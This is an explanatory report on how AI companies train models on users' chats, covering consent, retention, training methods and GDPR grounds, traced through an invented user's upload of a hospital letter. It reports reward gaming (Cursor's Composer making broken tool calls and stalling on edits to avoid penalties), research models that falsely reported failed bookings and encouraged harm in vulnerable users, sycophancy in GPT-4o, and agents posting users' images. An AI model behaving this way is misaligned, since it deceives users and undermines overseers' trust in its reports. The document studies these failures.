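# Training AI models on user conversations: licensing, consent and oversight

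## What user conversation data is and how it reaches a model

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants train their models partly on what people type into them. The rest of the training material comes from public web pages, datasets from other companies, hired trainers and model-generated text. Conversation data is what a user sends to an AI system (text, files, images, voice) and what the system answers. Interaction data records how the user reacts, such as by rating, editing or retrying an answer, or by accepting or ignoring a suggestion. Much of both is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, so training on it raises legal questions as well as technical ones.

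### One chat, from typing to weights

Ruth, an invented user, lives in Dublin, and her father has kidney disease. The hospital has sent him a letter with his name, date of birth, blood results and a consultant's signature. Ruth photographs the letter, uploads the photo to a chatbot on her free personal account, and asks what one of the results means and whether he can still take ibuprofen. The answer is long and full of terms she doesn't know, so she presses the thumbs-down button and asks again for plain words. The chatbot then gives her an answer she can read to him over the phone.

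The questions, the photograph and both answers are conversation data, while the thumbs-down and the retry are interaction data. Nearly all the personal data in the exchange is about her father, who has not agreed to any of this.

Two documents apply before a user types anything. The terms of service are a contract that includes the data licence, which lets the company use, copy or pass on what the user sends for stated purposes. The privacy policy is the company's account of what it does with personal data. When the code-hosting company GitHub decided to train on what users type into its Copilot coding assistant, it revised both documents together and explained the changes to users in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

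The company then stores the chat for a retention period, which is often stated in a product notice or help page. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, saved chats are deleted after 18 months unless the user picks another period. OpenAI says in a help article that it erases a ChatGPT chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it needs to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. De-identification means removing or changing details so that a record no longer points to a person. Whether Ruth can erase a chat by deleting it may therefore depend on whether the company has already de-identified it.

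According to the same OpenAI article, authorised staff and contractors may read a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or, if the user has not opted out, to improve the models. Google sends a subset of chats to reviewers, who judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. It disconnects chats from the account before contractors receive them, and keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deletes her history. Disconnecting the account does little to protect Ruth's father, because his name is in the letter. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers' policies, cites reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters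 identified at least one person from the chats they obtained.

Filtering comes next, but the developers' documents give little detail about it. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, commits to unlinking chats from the user's ID automatically and to filtering or obscuring sensitive data. Of the six developers in the Stanford study, only Microsoft listed the details it strips from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Outsiders cannot check whether such filters catch a date of birth in a photographed letter. Jennifer King, who led the study, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that people outside the companies do not know what data the developers remove or how they clean it.

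Whatever passes the filter can go into a training set, the collection of examples engineers run through a model. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a short public document, lists information from users as one source among several and puts the size of the datasets at trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ruth could not learn from it whether her chat is included. Uploads do get this far into a company's systems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Companies can also reuse a training set for later models, and Anthropic reserves the right to do so in its model training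 notice.

In the last step, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, in response to each batch of examples. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the nearest thing to a governing document here, describes models as retaining no copies of their training data. Yet it also describes removing duplicates to reduce the risk of a model repeating that data, a precaution that makes sense only if models sometimes repeat it. A model's ability to reproduce specific passages from its training data is called memorisation.

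Tracing a chat through all these stages requires reading many documents. King and colleagues needed 28 to cover the six companies, including six for OpenAI, and found practices in help pages that the main privacy policies did not mention.

### What happens in training

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early predictions are close to random, but they improve as training adjusts its weights slightly after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not consistently respond helpfully.

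Post-training teaches a model to answer users. OpenAI (2022) described this process for the first ChatGPT. Hired trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them, a step known as fine-tuning. OpenAI then took messages the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers the way the trainers would. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot's weights so that its answers scored higher.

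Developers also train classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. A company may want Ruth's chat for a classifier but not for the chatbot itself. For example, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules, and it lists this use separately from the user's training setting.

### Why reactions are worth collecting

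Ruth's question adds little as training text for a developer that has already collected the many public web pages explaining kidney blood tests. But her conversation also shows that she couldn't follow one explanation and that a shorter one worked, which no web page records. Her thumbs-down is a judgement of a particular answer by someone who needed that answer for something. Together with the retry, it makes a comparison much like those OpenAI's trainers produced for the reward model, though a rough one because she had also changed the question.

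Coding assistants yield still more data on user reactions, because programmers respond to suggestions as they type. GitHub lists among the data it may collect the suggestions a user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, the user's movements between files, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub calls all of this "interaction data", along with prompts and other code. Limiting the term to reactions is more useful, because a company may want the reactions but have little use for the text. GitHub reports that after it began training on data from Microsoft employees, users accepted more of the assistant's suggestions in several programming languages. It published no figures with that statement, and accepted suggestions are not always correct.

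Rating a response can also make the conversation available for training. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that allows training and then submits feedback, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads, and may use all of it to develop its models. Anthropic also treats material that users send through the thumbs buttons as available for training. Ruth may think of her thumbs-down as a complaint about one answer, but either company could then train on her father's letter, whatever her settings were.

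### Licence, notice and consent

Licences, privacy notices and consent are easy to confuse, and a company can have one without the others. A licence is a permission in a contract. A privacy notice informs people without requiring their agreement. Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of her data, and she can withdraw it later.

European law requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent is one of several. Google lists different grounds for different uses of data in Gemini. It relies on its contract with the user when it answers her question, and on legitimate interests when it uses her chats to improve its models. The legitimate interests ground allows use without consent if the use passes a three-part test. Google asks for consent before it uses audio recordings for improvement. If Ruth had read the letter aloud, Google would have needed her consent to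 train on the recording, but it does not ask for consent to train on the typed version.

Ruth can license her own words, but she cannot consent for her father, who plays no part in any of this. European law gives him a right to object afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both let people who have never had an account submit such requests, but warn that they may refuse them.

Under an opt-in system, a company trains on a user's data only if the user takes a step to allow it. Under an opt-out system, it trains unless the user takes a step to refuse. The refusal may not cover past conversations; according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it applies to new ones. Companies and their critics sometimes disagree about which label applies. Anthropic's training notice refers to users who have "opted into" training, but King and colleagues class Anthropic, since its policy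 change in September 2025, among the companies that train by default.

European law also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic is the controller for Ruth's personal account. If a clerk at the hospital pastes the same letter into an account the hospital pays for, the hospital is the controller and Anthropic is its processor. A processor that trained its own models on the letter without the controller's instructions would be deciding for itself why to use the data, which is the controller's role.

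### Three routes to a developer

Most conversation data comes from the developer's own users, as Ruth's did. The developer already holds these chats, but what it may do with them is an open question.

Some conversation data comes from customers who agree to share it in return for something. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but it invites companies that build on its models to share their prompts, answers and test results, which could lead to models better suited to their work. The return can also be a payment, as when OpenAI ran a feedback contest at ChatGPT's launch with prizes of up to $500 in credits. In these cases someone deliberately chooses to share the data, though in a business the choice is usually made by an administrator rather than the people who typed the prompts.

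The remaining route is to buy conversation records from a third party, such as a firm with years of customer-support chats or staff messages. Anthropic lists "non-public datasets obtained from businesses" among its sources, and OpenAI lists data from partners, but neither says whether this data includes conversations. The people in such conversations may have no relationship with the developer, and so no settings page where they can opt out.

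### From research preview to default

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a free research preview, saying that one reason was to get feedback from users. Paid trainers had taught the model to converse. Once people started using it, their conversations also became a source of training data.

Business customers soon got different terms. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models, unless the customer opts in. Among the six companies in the Stanford study, Anthropic was the last still asking consumers for permission before training on their chats. After it stopped, King and colleagues concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova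 chatbot. GitHub adopted the same default for individual Copilot users on 24 April 2026 and called it established industry practice. That September, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) described training by default as the norm at most major chatbots.

King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which paying customers get privacy by default, while ordinary consumers must ask for it or cannot have it. More precisely, the default depends on having a business account, since people who pay for Copilot Pro or Claude Pro are still treated as consumers.

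### Who has to decide what

A company that wants to train on chats like Ruth's has to make a series of decisions, most of which depend on an earlier one. Research and product staff have to settle what the data is for, such as better answers or a safety classifier, because lawyers need a stated purpose to test a legal ground. The lawyers then choose the ground and draft a licence that covers the purpose. Designers turn this into a question or a setting, which the user answers or leaves alone. In a business account, the customer's administrator chooses for everyone. Engineers decide what to strip out, who may open the stored chats and when to erase them. The research team decides which models to train on the remaining data. That choice is the hardest to reverse, since deleting a stored chat does not change a model that has already trained on it. Executives decide whether to buy records from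 outside or sell their own. Regulators, auditors and courts mostly get involved afterwards, and have to rely on whatever records the company kept of its decisions.

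## Deciding what the data is for: gains and failures of training on users

"Improving our models" can mean several kinds of work, each of which uses different data from users' chats. An engineer might want a user's question, the model's answer, the user's thumbs-down, or just a count of how many users asked again. Researchers therefore have to choose a training method before anyone can judge whether the company needs to keep the chat.

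### Imitating good answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI used as a step in training the first ChatGPT. The model learns to imitate whatever examples it is given, so someone has to pick out good answers first. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses ideal responses written by people or existing models.

Logged chats are a poor source of answers to train on. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the answers in a set of real ChatGPT conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older versions of ChatGPT had written the answers, and users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer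 whose current model is better than the one in its logs should keep at most the questions and get new answers to them.

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Much of the research on learning from users relies on it.

### Learning preferences from ratings

Ratings let a model learn from bad answers too. The reward model behind the first ChatGPT learned from people's rankings of alternative answers, and the usual way to do this rests on a short formula:

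P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

In this formula, a and b are answers to the same question, and r is the score the reward model gives each one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 for a lead of one point, and 0.95 for a lead of three. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

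A lone thumbs-up does not fit this formula, because there is no answer b to compare with answer a and so no difference to compute. The formula cannot supply a fixed score for "approved" either, because adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Pairing the thumbs-up with a thumbs-down from another chat doesn't help, since the two answers respond to different questions and one of the users may be harder to please. Even Ruth's two answers make only a rough pair, because she changed the question in between.

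Developers have found ways to train on user feedback without pairs of answers to compare. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to predict how likely a user is to react to an answer with a "Love" emoji. That prediction can serve as a reward. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues created the second answer by having a model rewrite the first in light of the user's complaint, then treated the rewrite as the preferred answer.

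A typed complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to compute a training signal for each word of the model's reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a needless sentence after its yes, and the user objects. The method computes the probability the model assigns to each word of its reply, first given the question alone and then given both the question and the objection. The signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. The needless words are less probable given the objection, so their signal is negative and training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training barely changes the model.

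### Learning from what users do

A company can also learn from people who never rate anything. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher average reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%.

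The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers were interrupted less, which is useful, but that doesn't mean their code was better.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current version of the model, because once the weights change, reactions to the old version no longer reliably show how to improve the new one. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. The algorithm has to change the probability of a particular suggestion in a particular piece of code, so it needs both the suggestion and the code, not just a count of acceptances. But the code soon loses its value for this training, so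 the company has little technical reason to store it for months.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a cycle of about five hours, with automatic tests before each release. They also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, a comparison on people's real work is better evidence than a benchmark score, even when the effects are this small.

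Composer also learned to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving. This is true as long as the users can see what went wrong.

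### Classifiers and tests

To build a misuse classifier, reviewers label a sample of chats, engineers train a model to reproduce the labels, and someone sets the score above which the system flags a chat. Even a low error rate on harmless chats can make most flags wrong. Suppose one chat in 1,000 is misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of the misuse but also flags 1% of the harmless chats. Out of 100,000 chats, it flags 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than nine flags in ten are mistakes. A developer can commission or generate examples of misuse, but it cannot measure the error rate on harmless chats without a sample of what its users ordinarily write.

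A classifier may not work on a new kind of conversation. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built one to detect whether a user's reaction means success or failure. The target was for it to mistake no more than 3% of negative reactions for positive ones. Kongsilp then retrained it nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and testing on that type. The error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering.

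Real conversations also supply questions for tests. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArenaHard, a test of 500 difficult questions from the site, has a 98.6% correlation with the site's own rankings. Tests like this go out of date. English fell from over 80% of the site's prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The tests also reflect the interests of whoever supplied the questions. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. But 500 questions is few enough that a company could ask each person who wrote one for permission.

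### How much user data improves a model

Singh and colleagues also tested the value of user data in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a model from Cohere, where several of them work, three times, changing only the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix. With no Arena data, the model beat Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the ArenaHard questions. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model much better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask, but did not increase its general knowledge.

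Singh and colleagues treat this as a warning about leaderboards, and some of the gain may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. But a company whose users are its customers wants its model to get better at what they ask, so for that company the same figures are a good argument for training on users' questions.

It is less clear whether users' reactions to answers are as useful for training as their requests. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and used a judge model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones in WildChat. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without the user's complaint, and 52.0% after training on answers rewritten with it. Most of the gain therefore came from users' requests rather than their comments on the answers. On AlpacaEval,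 the complaints made almost no difference (34.7% without, 35.2% with).

The same experiment shows how much the reactions need filtering. When Jin and colleagues skipped the step that filters out low-quality examples, the gain in user-based tests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Variety also helped, as a training set from 1,268 users gave better results than one of similar size from ten users. In a small study, ten participants preferred the two trained models' answers to the original model's in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

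Kleine Buening and colleagues found smaller gains with their word-by-word method. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for feedback, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. When they trained it on a random sample of the same size, its AlpacaEval score rose to only 50.7%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

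Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used KTO to train the model Vicuna-7B towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. Its score on WildBench, a demanding test made from real users' questions, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of chats and to 24.3 with another. Training on new answers from a stronger model helped more. Answers that took the user's complaint into account usually worked better than those that ignored it on MT-Bench, an easier test, but worse on WildBench. Praise was itself a doubtful signal. The requests that earned it were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thank a model for going along with something it should have refused.

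Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem lies partly in using models as judges. Given 1,000 real complaints, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the complaint and in 70% when it couldn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when only the answer informed by the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model picked that answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If automatic judges miss real corrections this often, studies that rely on them, including that of Liu and colleagues, may understate the value of feedback.

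The reply is weaker than its numbers make it look. On real chats, "fixed" meant that another model judged the answer to have addressed the complaint, which favours answers written with the complaint in view. Human annotators agreed with those judgements only a little more than would be expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement). The experiment also tested revising answers rather than training on them. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own count, only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, such as a user saying, after getting a pasta recipe, that it should have been vegan.

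The studies support collecting users' questions more strongly than collecting their reactions to chat answers. Code is the exception, because programmers' decisions to keep or reject edits are frequent, easy to record and tied to a result.

### When approval and quality part ways

A thumbs-up means that a user liked an answer, and people like some answers for bad reasons. Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 0.9 and a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.85 chance. If the reward is quality plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up, where w is the weight given to approval, the honest answer gets 0.9 + 0.60w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.85w. The rewards are equal at w = 1.2. At w = 1 the honest answer gets the higher reward, 1.50 to 1.45, but at w = 1.5 the flattering answer does, 1.875 to 1.80.

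Past that point, the share of users who approve rises from 60% towards 85% while quality drops, so anyone who watches only the ratings sees an improvement. A company can also pass that point without changing w. If w stays at 1 and other changes cut the weight on quality from 1 to 0.8, flattery scores higher, by 1.33 to 1.32.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

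OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has called its explanation an early assessment.

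The year before, Williams and colleagues had produced much worse behaviour by using KTO to train a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would approve. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

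The reward formula shows why a small minority is enough. With w at 0.5, the honest answer earns more than flattery with the typical user, 1.20 to 1.03. With someone who approves of honest answers 20% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time, flattery earns more, 1.05 to 1.00. A model that can tell the two users apart therefore earns the most by flattering only the second. The manipulative models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Screening the training chats with a judge model helped somewhat, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead. However, the targets were easy to spot in the simulation, because Williams and colleagues had written gullibility into the vulnerable users' background descriptions.

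Later work supports this. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Training for warmth alone may also make models less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), it raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. The ChatGPT and Composer episodes are milder cases from live products, and neither company reports a model that singled out vulnerable people.

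Companies have a commercial reason to weight users' approval heavily. Meta's researchers found that when the share of thumbs-up among a new user's ratings was ten points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. "Love" reactions, which tended to go to encouraging, positive answers, were more strongly linked to staying active. These correlations don't prove that pleasing answers keep people coming back, but a product team could easily read them that way.

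Users can also mislead a model out of politeness, or because they don't know the outcome. In Kongsilp's experiments, small models trained each night on the day's apparent successes with simulated users. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it, even though the classifier had read the thanks correctly. In a separate shopping test, Kongsilp compared 97 two-week runs and found that models with more failures among their training examples tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

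A programmer usually finds out when code doesn't run, but Ruth can't tell whether the answer about ibuprofen was right. She knows only whether she understood it, so a thumbs-up from her would show only that. A developer that wants to reward accuracy in medical, legal or financial answers has to pay someone who can judge it.

### Which purposes need raw chats

| Purpose | What the developer needs | What could stand in for users' chats |
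|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | Realistic questions; logged answers add little | Volunteers' questions, with answers by experts or a stronger model |
| Learning preferences | Two answers to one question, and a choice between them | Paid raters, or volunteers who compare answers side by side |
| Learning from live behaviour | Prompt, output and reaction, from the current version, for a short time | Simulated tasks, in part |
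| Misuse classifiers | Examples of misuse, and a sample of ordinary chats | Synthetic examples of misuse, but not the ordinary sample |
| Tests from real traffic | Hundreds or a few thousand varied questions | Volunteers' questions, renewed regularly |
| Comparing two versions | Counts of ratings, retries and kept edits | Nothing, as counts are enough |

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out errors in 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems without correcting them. Training on these exchanges raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users are less convincing as a guide to what people want. Cursor's engineers say they train on live use because they find the programmer much harder to simulate than the computer.

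Companies that train on everyone by default underestimate volunteers as an alternative. Most of the public evidence that user data improves models comes from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, whose users went to a site set up to collect conversations or votes. Volunteers are not typical users, and they may leave out the private matters on which a chatbot most needs to improve. These gaps are a reason to recruit more widely or to pay participants. They justify training on everyone by default only if the company can name something volunteers fail to supply, such as a rare language or a fault that appears once in a million chats.

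Training on raw text also carries a risk of memorisation that training on a count of ratings does not. A team that wants clearer medical answers could record that a user found an explanation of a blood test too difficult, without including the hospital letter. Only a team teaching a model to read photographed documents needs images like the one Ruth uploaded, and it could pay people to photograph invented letters instead.

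## Finding a lawful ground for training

In Europe, a provider that has decided it needs to train on its users' raw chats must choose a legal ground before it starts. In the United States it usually needs no ground, but it can break the law by breaking promises it made when it collected the chats. China, South Korea and Canada rely mainly on consent.

### Two grounds that could work in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers six grounds for using personal data. Four of them (contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task) don't fit a private company that trains on chats. The contract ground comes closest, but a chatbot can answer a user's question without training on it afterwards. That leaves consent and legitimate interests.

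Consent requires a clear action by someone who knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse without being disadvantaged. A setting that is already on when she opens her account is not consent. A provider that trains by default in Europe is therefore relying on legitimate interests, even if its help pages call this consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, notes in *Opinion 28/2024* that the GDPR ranks no legal ground above another. In practice, a company relying on consent needs users to opt in, while one relying on legitimate interests can include all users by default. A user who objects must give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers.

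Consent is far more practical for chats than for web pages. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the EDPB's recent guidance on scraping as effectively ruling out consent for scraped data. A scraper usually has no contact with the people whose pages it copies, whereas a chatbot provider can ask users for consent when they next log in. A provider may still prefer to rely on legitimate interests because requiring consent would leave it with fewer people's chats, but it can't justify that choice by claiming it has no way to ask.

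### The three-part test, applied to chats

The EDPB's opinion, requested by the Irish data protection authority, is the closest thing Europe has to instructions for training on user data. To rely on legitimate interests, a provider must show that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to do so, and that users' interests do not outweigh its own. It must also document its reasoning.

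The purpose part is easy to pass. The interest must be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples of interests that may qualify include developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraudulent content. A provider should still write down something narrower than "improving our models", such as teaching a model to explain medical results in plain words, because authorities can weigh a precise interest more easily. However, a narrow purpose usually justifies using less data.

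Necessity is harder to establish because the provider has to show both that training on chats would serve the purpose and that no less intrusive method would do. The experiment with Chatbot Arena data supports the first point, but volunteers supplied the questions, which suggests that a less intrusive method could work.

The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, it also quotes Miguel Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who argued in a 2008 case that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Under the EDPB's wording, a provider could reject volunteers by showing that their chats produce a somewhat worse model, while under Maduro's it would have to show that the worse model was not good enough. Maduro was writing about a German government register of foreigners, and the EDPB's wording is the safer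 guide to what authorities will ask of a company. A provider that has never tried volunteers or synthetic data can't meet either standard, because it has nothing to compare.

Necessity also limits how much personal data a company can use, and the EDPB tells authorities to pay particular attention to the amount. If a safety team needs 100,000 ordinary chats to measure how often its classifier flags harmless ones, that need doesn't justify putting every user's chats into a training set.

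The balancing test decides most cases. It weighs the value of a better model against users' control over their data and the chance that the model will later reproduce some of that data. The EDPB allows a company to count the model's value to users in its own favor. It gives extra weight to users' interests when the data is highly private, such as financial or location data, when it concerns children, or when there is a lot of it. A large provider's chat logs are likely to meet all three conditions.

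Much then depends on what users reasonably expect. The provider is better placed than a scraper because it deals with Ruth directly, knows how to reach her and can explain what it does. But the EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make users expect training. It also suggests asking whether the company uses data only to adapt the service for one person or to change it for everybody. Ruth may well expect the chatbot to remember next week that her father has kidney disease, but that doesn't mean she expects his letter to help train a model for millions of strangers.

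In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which was open for comment until 30 October. The draft does not cover data an organisation already holds, but its reasoning about expectations also applies to chats. The EDPB generally considers people more likely to expect reuse of something they have made visible to everyone, and it lists avoiding pages behind a login as a safeguard. Its example of a text model that would generally pass the balancing test trains only on freely accessible material that people have clearly made public. Ruth's chat is behind a login, and she has shown it to nobody. Unlike a scraper, the chatbot provider can inform her and ask her permission, but if it does neither, its case is weaker than the scraper's.

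A 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority concerned Facebook's practice of combining its own data with data from other sites and apps. The Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the interests of users who could not expect such extensive use of their data, particularly if the user was a child. A chatbot provider that uses only its own chats collects data less widely, though what people type into a chatbot can be more intimate than a record of pages they visited.

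Safeguards can rescue a provider that would otherwise lose on balance, but only if they go beyond what the law already demands. Honouring the ordinary right to object earns nothing extra. Offering an opt-out before training begins, with no reasons required, does. The EDPB also suggests:

- waiting for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to act;
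- erasing data on request even where the GDPR would not require it;
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, with enough detail for the company to test the claim.

Suppose a provider switches training on for every account, mentions it in the privacy policy and uses the chats the next day. Users would not expect this, and the provider would probably lack a lawful ground for that reason alone. Another provider trains only on a sample of adults' chats, tells each user on screen, lets them refuse without giving a reason and waits a month before using the chats. It has a reasonable case for training on ordinary conversations about recipes, code or travel. Both providers would still need to deal with sensitive material, such as a hospital letter.

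### Health data and people who never signed up

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and several other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. To train on such data, a company needs both a lawful ground and an exception, and for private chats the obvious exception is explicit consent. Ruth could consent to the use of data about her own symptoms, but not her father's.

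Scrapers may have a way around the prohibition on processing sensitive data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice considered search engines, which inevitably list some pages containing such data. It held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, this reasoning might extend to scraping for AI training if the scraper's activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways. The sensitive data would also have to be incidental, left over despite efforts to avoid it and hard to detect in advance, and the scraper would have to take steps to stop it from spreading.

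Chatbots fit this exception poorly. A search engine points to pages that other people have published, while a chatbot provider receives and stores private messages. Providers know that people ask about their health, and many welcome this. They can filter conversations before training and ask users for permission, neither of which a search engine can easily do for the whole web. A cautious provider would therefore keep health conversations out of training unless the user has explicitly agreed, and even then would leave out uploaded documents about other people, although this would mean losing some of the data it most wants.

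Filters will miss some letters that contain sensitive data. For scraping, the EDPB says that using any sensitive data left after filtering is unlawful unless an exception covers it, and it allows the search-engine reasoning only case by case. A chatbot provider has no stronger protection, so it should at least be able to show how often its filter fails.

### Telling people when their data is collected

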